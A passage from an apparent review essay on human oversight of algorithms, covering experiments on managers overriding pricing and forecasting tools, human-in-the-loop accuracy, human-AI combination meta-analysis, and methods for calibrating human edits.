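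The two experiments also differed in where the merchants intervened. Overriding the tool's decision is outcome control, and adjusting a forecast that the algorithm then uses is process control. A merchant who adjusts the forecast contributes what she knows about demand and leaves the stock calculation to the algorithm, while one who overrides the decision has to judge demand and calculate stock herself. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments may have differed in other ways and nobody compared the two kinds of control within one experiment.

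The online fashion retailer Zalando uses an algorithm to set discounts of up to 70 per cent, which its category managers can override. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments there for *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*; three of the four researchers work for the company. The managers have the advantage of following fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, and they intervene only where they see room for improvement. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it.

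In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocking only the overrides that the company predicted would do badly raised profits. In the second, which covered 650,000 products in eight countries, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. This makes sense because managers can only lower the algorithm's price, and a lower price tends to sell more at a thinner margin. The overrides that the company expected to do well did raise profits.

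The near-zero average effect on profit therefore hid both good and bad overrides. The company could tell them apart in advance by comparing the profit margins it predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. Because this method judged managers by the system's own predictions, it could have blocked the very overrides that relied on knowledge the system lacked, but it worked well enough to be useful in these experiments.

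Preventing rare disasters is another reason to let people override prices. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that unsupervised algorithms priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. An experiment lasting a few weeks could easily miss the value of preventing one such failure.

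### More willing, more confident and less accurate

Chugunova and Sele had suggested in their review that people accept an algorithm more readily when they keep authority over the decision. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* with 292 people, using the student maths forecasts from Dietvorst's experiments. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another participant, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it as much as they liked, which is known as having a human in the loop.

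| | Could not change it | Could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | 7 points more |
| Confidence in their predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average distance from the true result, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

People who could edit were more confident and less accurate. The loss of accuracy is small but statistically significant.

The edits were about as good as chance. People moved the recommendations by 6.9 percentiles on average, counting the ones they left alone, and this raised the average error by 0.6. If no edit overshot, about 46 per cent of the total movement went the right way:

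$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{0.6}{6.9}\right) \approx 0.46$$

Some edits must have overshot, so the real share was probably a little higher.

The monitors changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, although the screen already showed the recommendation as the answer. But they changed the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, slightly less often than the others (60 against 64 per cent), and by less when they did (9.6 against 11.3 percentiles). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an emergency brake.

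This is a hard test for any monitor, since participants saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. They could not distinguish a student who would do far better than her profile suggested from other students with the same profile. Experts with information of their own might do better, as the Zalando managers sometimes did. Sele and Chugunova's participants nevertheless wanted people to monitor important automated decisions. Their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

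### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (This is Michelle Vaccaro, not the Vaccaro who studied placebo settings.) Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

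Effects in the table are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Where the AI was better than people, adding a person reduced accuracy compared with the AI alone, yet people still did much better with the AI than without it (+0.74). A manager in this position can correctly see that the AI has improved her decisions. But her own results don't show that the AI would have done better without her, so she can wrongly believe that she improves its accuracy.

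The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination. Researchers use the same experiment to determine which was better, so part of the better one's lead may be luck. This could matter where people and AI were about equally good, but it can hardly account for a gap as large as −0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On bird pictures, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

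The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), but the average was positive when they created something such as a text or image (+0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task is significant, although the gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 results and is not significantly different from zero. Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference on average, which is reason for caution about the benefits of the confidence displays in the experiments by Vantrepotte and Chen. The results varied greatly, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of the variation.

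AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023. If the pattern holds, the AI alone will be better at more decisions, and giving a person the final say on those will reduce accuracy. This is an extrapolation, though, and the experiments left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

### Feeling helped and being helped

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries access to the same factory data through either a dashboard of charts and filters or a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Everyone did three tasks of increasing complexity and then rated how demanding each had been.

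| Task | Accuracy with chatbot and dashboard | Seconds with chatbot and dashboard | Extra workload felt with the dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 93% and 86% | 81 and 118 | 1.74 |
| Middle | 87% and 83% | 209 and 181 | 0.91 |
| Hardest | 47% and 50% | 380 and 339 | 0.78 |

The last column uses the scale of the researchers' statistical model, on which zero means that both felt equally demanding. Over all three tasks combined, the chatbot felt clearly less demanding, but neither accuracy nor time differed significantly. The chatbot was reliably faster only on the easiest task, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it was also reliably more accurate there. On the hardest task, the chatbot still felt less demanding, though its users were, if anything, slower and no more accurate.

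If asked which system helped more, managers would probably choose the chatbot. It did reduce their effort more than the dashboard, but it did not improve their results more. The managers were no more willing to base a decision solely on the chatbot than on the dashboard, and they were more willing to rely on it only after checking its answer with another tool. Workload is not the same as control, and Figliè and colleagues did not ask how much control people felt.

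### How felt control can change a decision

The field experiments varied the right to override, or blocked overrides, but didn't measure how much control people felt. Explaining how that feeling affects decisions therefore requires combining these results with laboratory work, and some of the inferences connecting the two are weak.

A person who feels in control may stop looking too soon. In Kahai's experiment, users who expected more success had less desire to think further, though their performance did not differ, perhaps because stopping early often loses little. Suppose the true costs of possible plans typically vary by 5,000 around 100,000, and the model predicts them exactly. The best of five random plans costs about 94,200 on average and the best of ten about 92,300, so a manager who stops after five plans instead of ten loses about 1,900. She loses far more if she never tries a whole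 type of plan, such as letting the stock run down in the simulated factory.

Passing over a better tool can do far more damage than any of the edits in the studies above did. The students whose plans cost fourteen times as much as the planning rule's were indifferent between that rule and what-if analysis. A wish for control is only one possible reason they disregarded the rule, since nobody measured whether they did so because it would have left them with less to do.

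Harmful edits are the best documented of these costs, and against them stands the benefit of getting people to use a good algorithm at all. Let F be the share of people who use it when they can't edit and E the share when they can. Let A be the algorithm's average error, H the average error of people who work alone, and x the amount that edits add to the algorithm's error. Allowing edits lowers the average error of the whole group if

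$$(E - F)\,(H - A) > E\,x$$

Dietvorst and colleagues raised the share of people who chose the algorithm from 47 to 71 per cent by letting them edit its output by up to 10 percentiles. If edits add 0.6 percentiles of error, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the right to edit improves accuracy on average as long as people working alone are at least 1.8 percentiles worse than the algorithm. The 1.8 figure is only a rough guide because it combines results from two different groups of participants. Sele and Chugunova found a loss of accuracy because their participants chose between equally accurate sources, so nobody gained by moving to the algorithm and the edits only did harm.

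Having a say might also keep people alert, which would justify some loss of accuracy if they then caught serious failures, but there is little evidence for this. Sele and Chugunova's participants were active but missed the largest errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI, and incorrect support affected their judgments. Alertness should help most when the failure is obvious, like a product priced at a penny, or when the person has information that the system lacks.

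### Ways to improve calibration

Showing people their total results alongside the planning rule's improved both their beliefs and their performance. This comparison is very easy to make for forecasts, because editing a forecast usually doesn't change demand, so the company only has to save the algorithm's original number. It is harder for prices, because the company can't see what would have sold at the price the manager replaced. To find out, Zalando had to block some overrides and let others through.

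Saved forecasts also show how much weight a manager's edits deserve. The company can calculate

$$b = \frac{\text{average of } d\,(y-a)}{\text{average of } d^2}$$

and apply only that fraction of each edit. Her edits improve the forecasts in full only if b is more than one half, by the condition at the start of this section. The manager who shifts forecasts by 5 and goes the right way 60 per cent of the time has a b of 0.4. Applied in full, her edits raise the mean squared error from 100 to 105. If the company applies 40 per cent of each one, a shift of 2, the error falls to 96 and she still has a say. She may start to make larger edits once she learns that the company shrinks them, so it would have to keep recalculating. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* includes models of a similar kind, which correct for the biases in the adjustments.

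Recorded predictions show how well a manager judges the value of her own edits. Suppose that before each override she writes down how likely it is to beat the algorithm, and that she usually writes 80 per cent. If 22 of 40 overrides succeed, she is overconfident, since someone who was right 80 per cent of the time would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries. Three successes in five overrides would not show overconfidence, because the same person would get three or fewer 26 per cent of the time. The method therefore suits weekly forecasts much better than yearly plans. Matschak and colleagues similarly advise recording one's own judgment first, but this advice is untested.

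Some remedies guide or limit the edits themselves. Hewage, Perera and De Baets (2022), in *Forecast adjustments during post-promotional periods*, ran laboratory experiments on forecasts before, during and after sales promotions. They conclude that forecasters need structured support, particularly after a promotion ends, when quantitative information can reduce harmful adjustments. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends limiting adjustments to quantitative forecasts. A limit on size caps the error an edit can add, but a strict one would also stop the large adjustments that helped most in the four supply-chain companies. Asking for a written reason for every edit might separate good edits from bad ones better than a size limit.

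Attempts to get people to follow AI advice only when it is right have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that the researchers' intervention had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about managers with years of experience.

Access to their own record may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In a trial of firms' forecasts listed by the Innovation Growth Lab, financial incentives made the forecasts more realistic, but firms may not have fully benefited from easy access to data on their past performance. A forecasting screen could show a manager, next to the box where she types her edit, how accurate her last 40 edits were compared with the figures she replaced, so that she doesn't have to look up her record.
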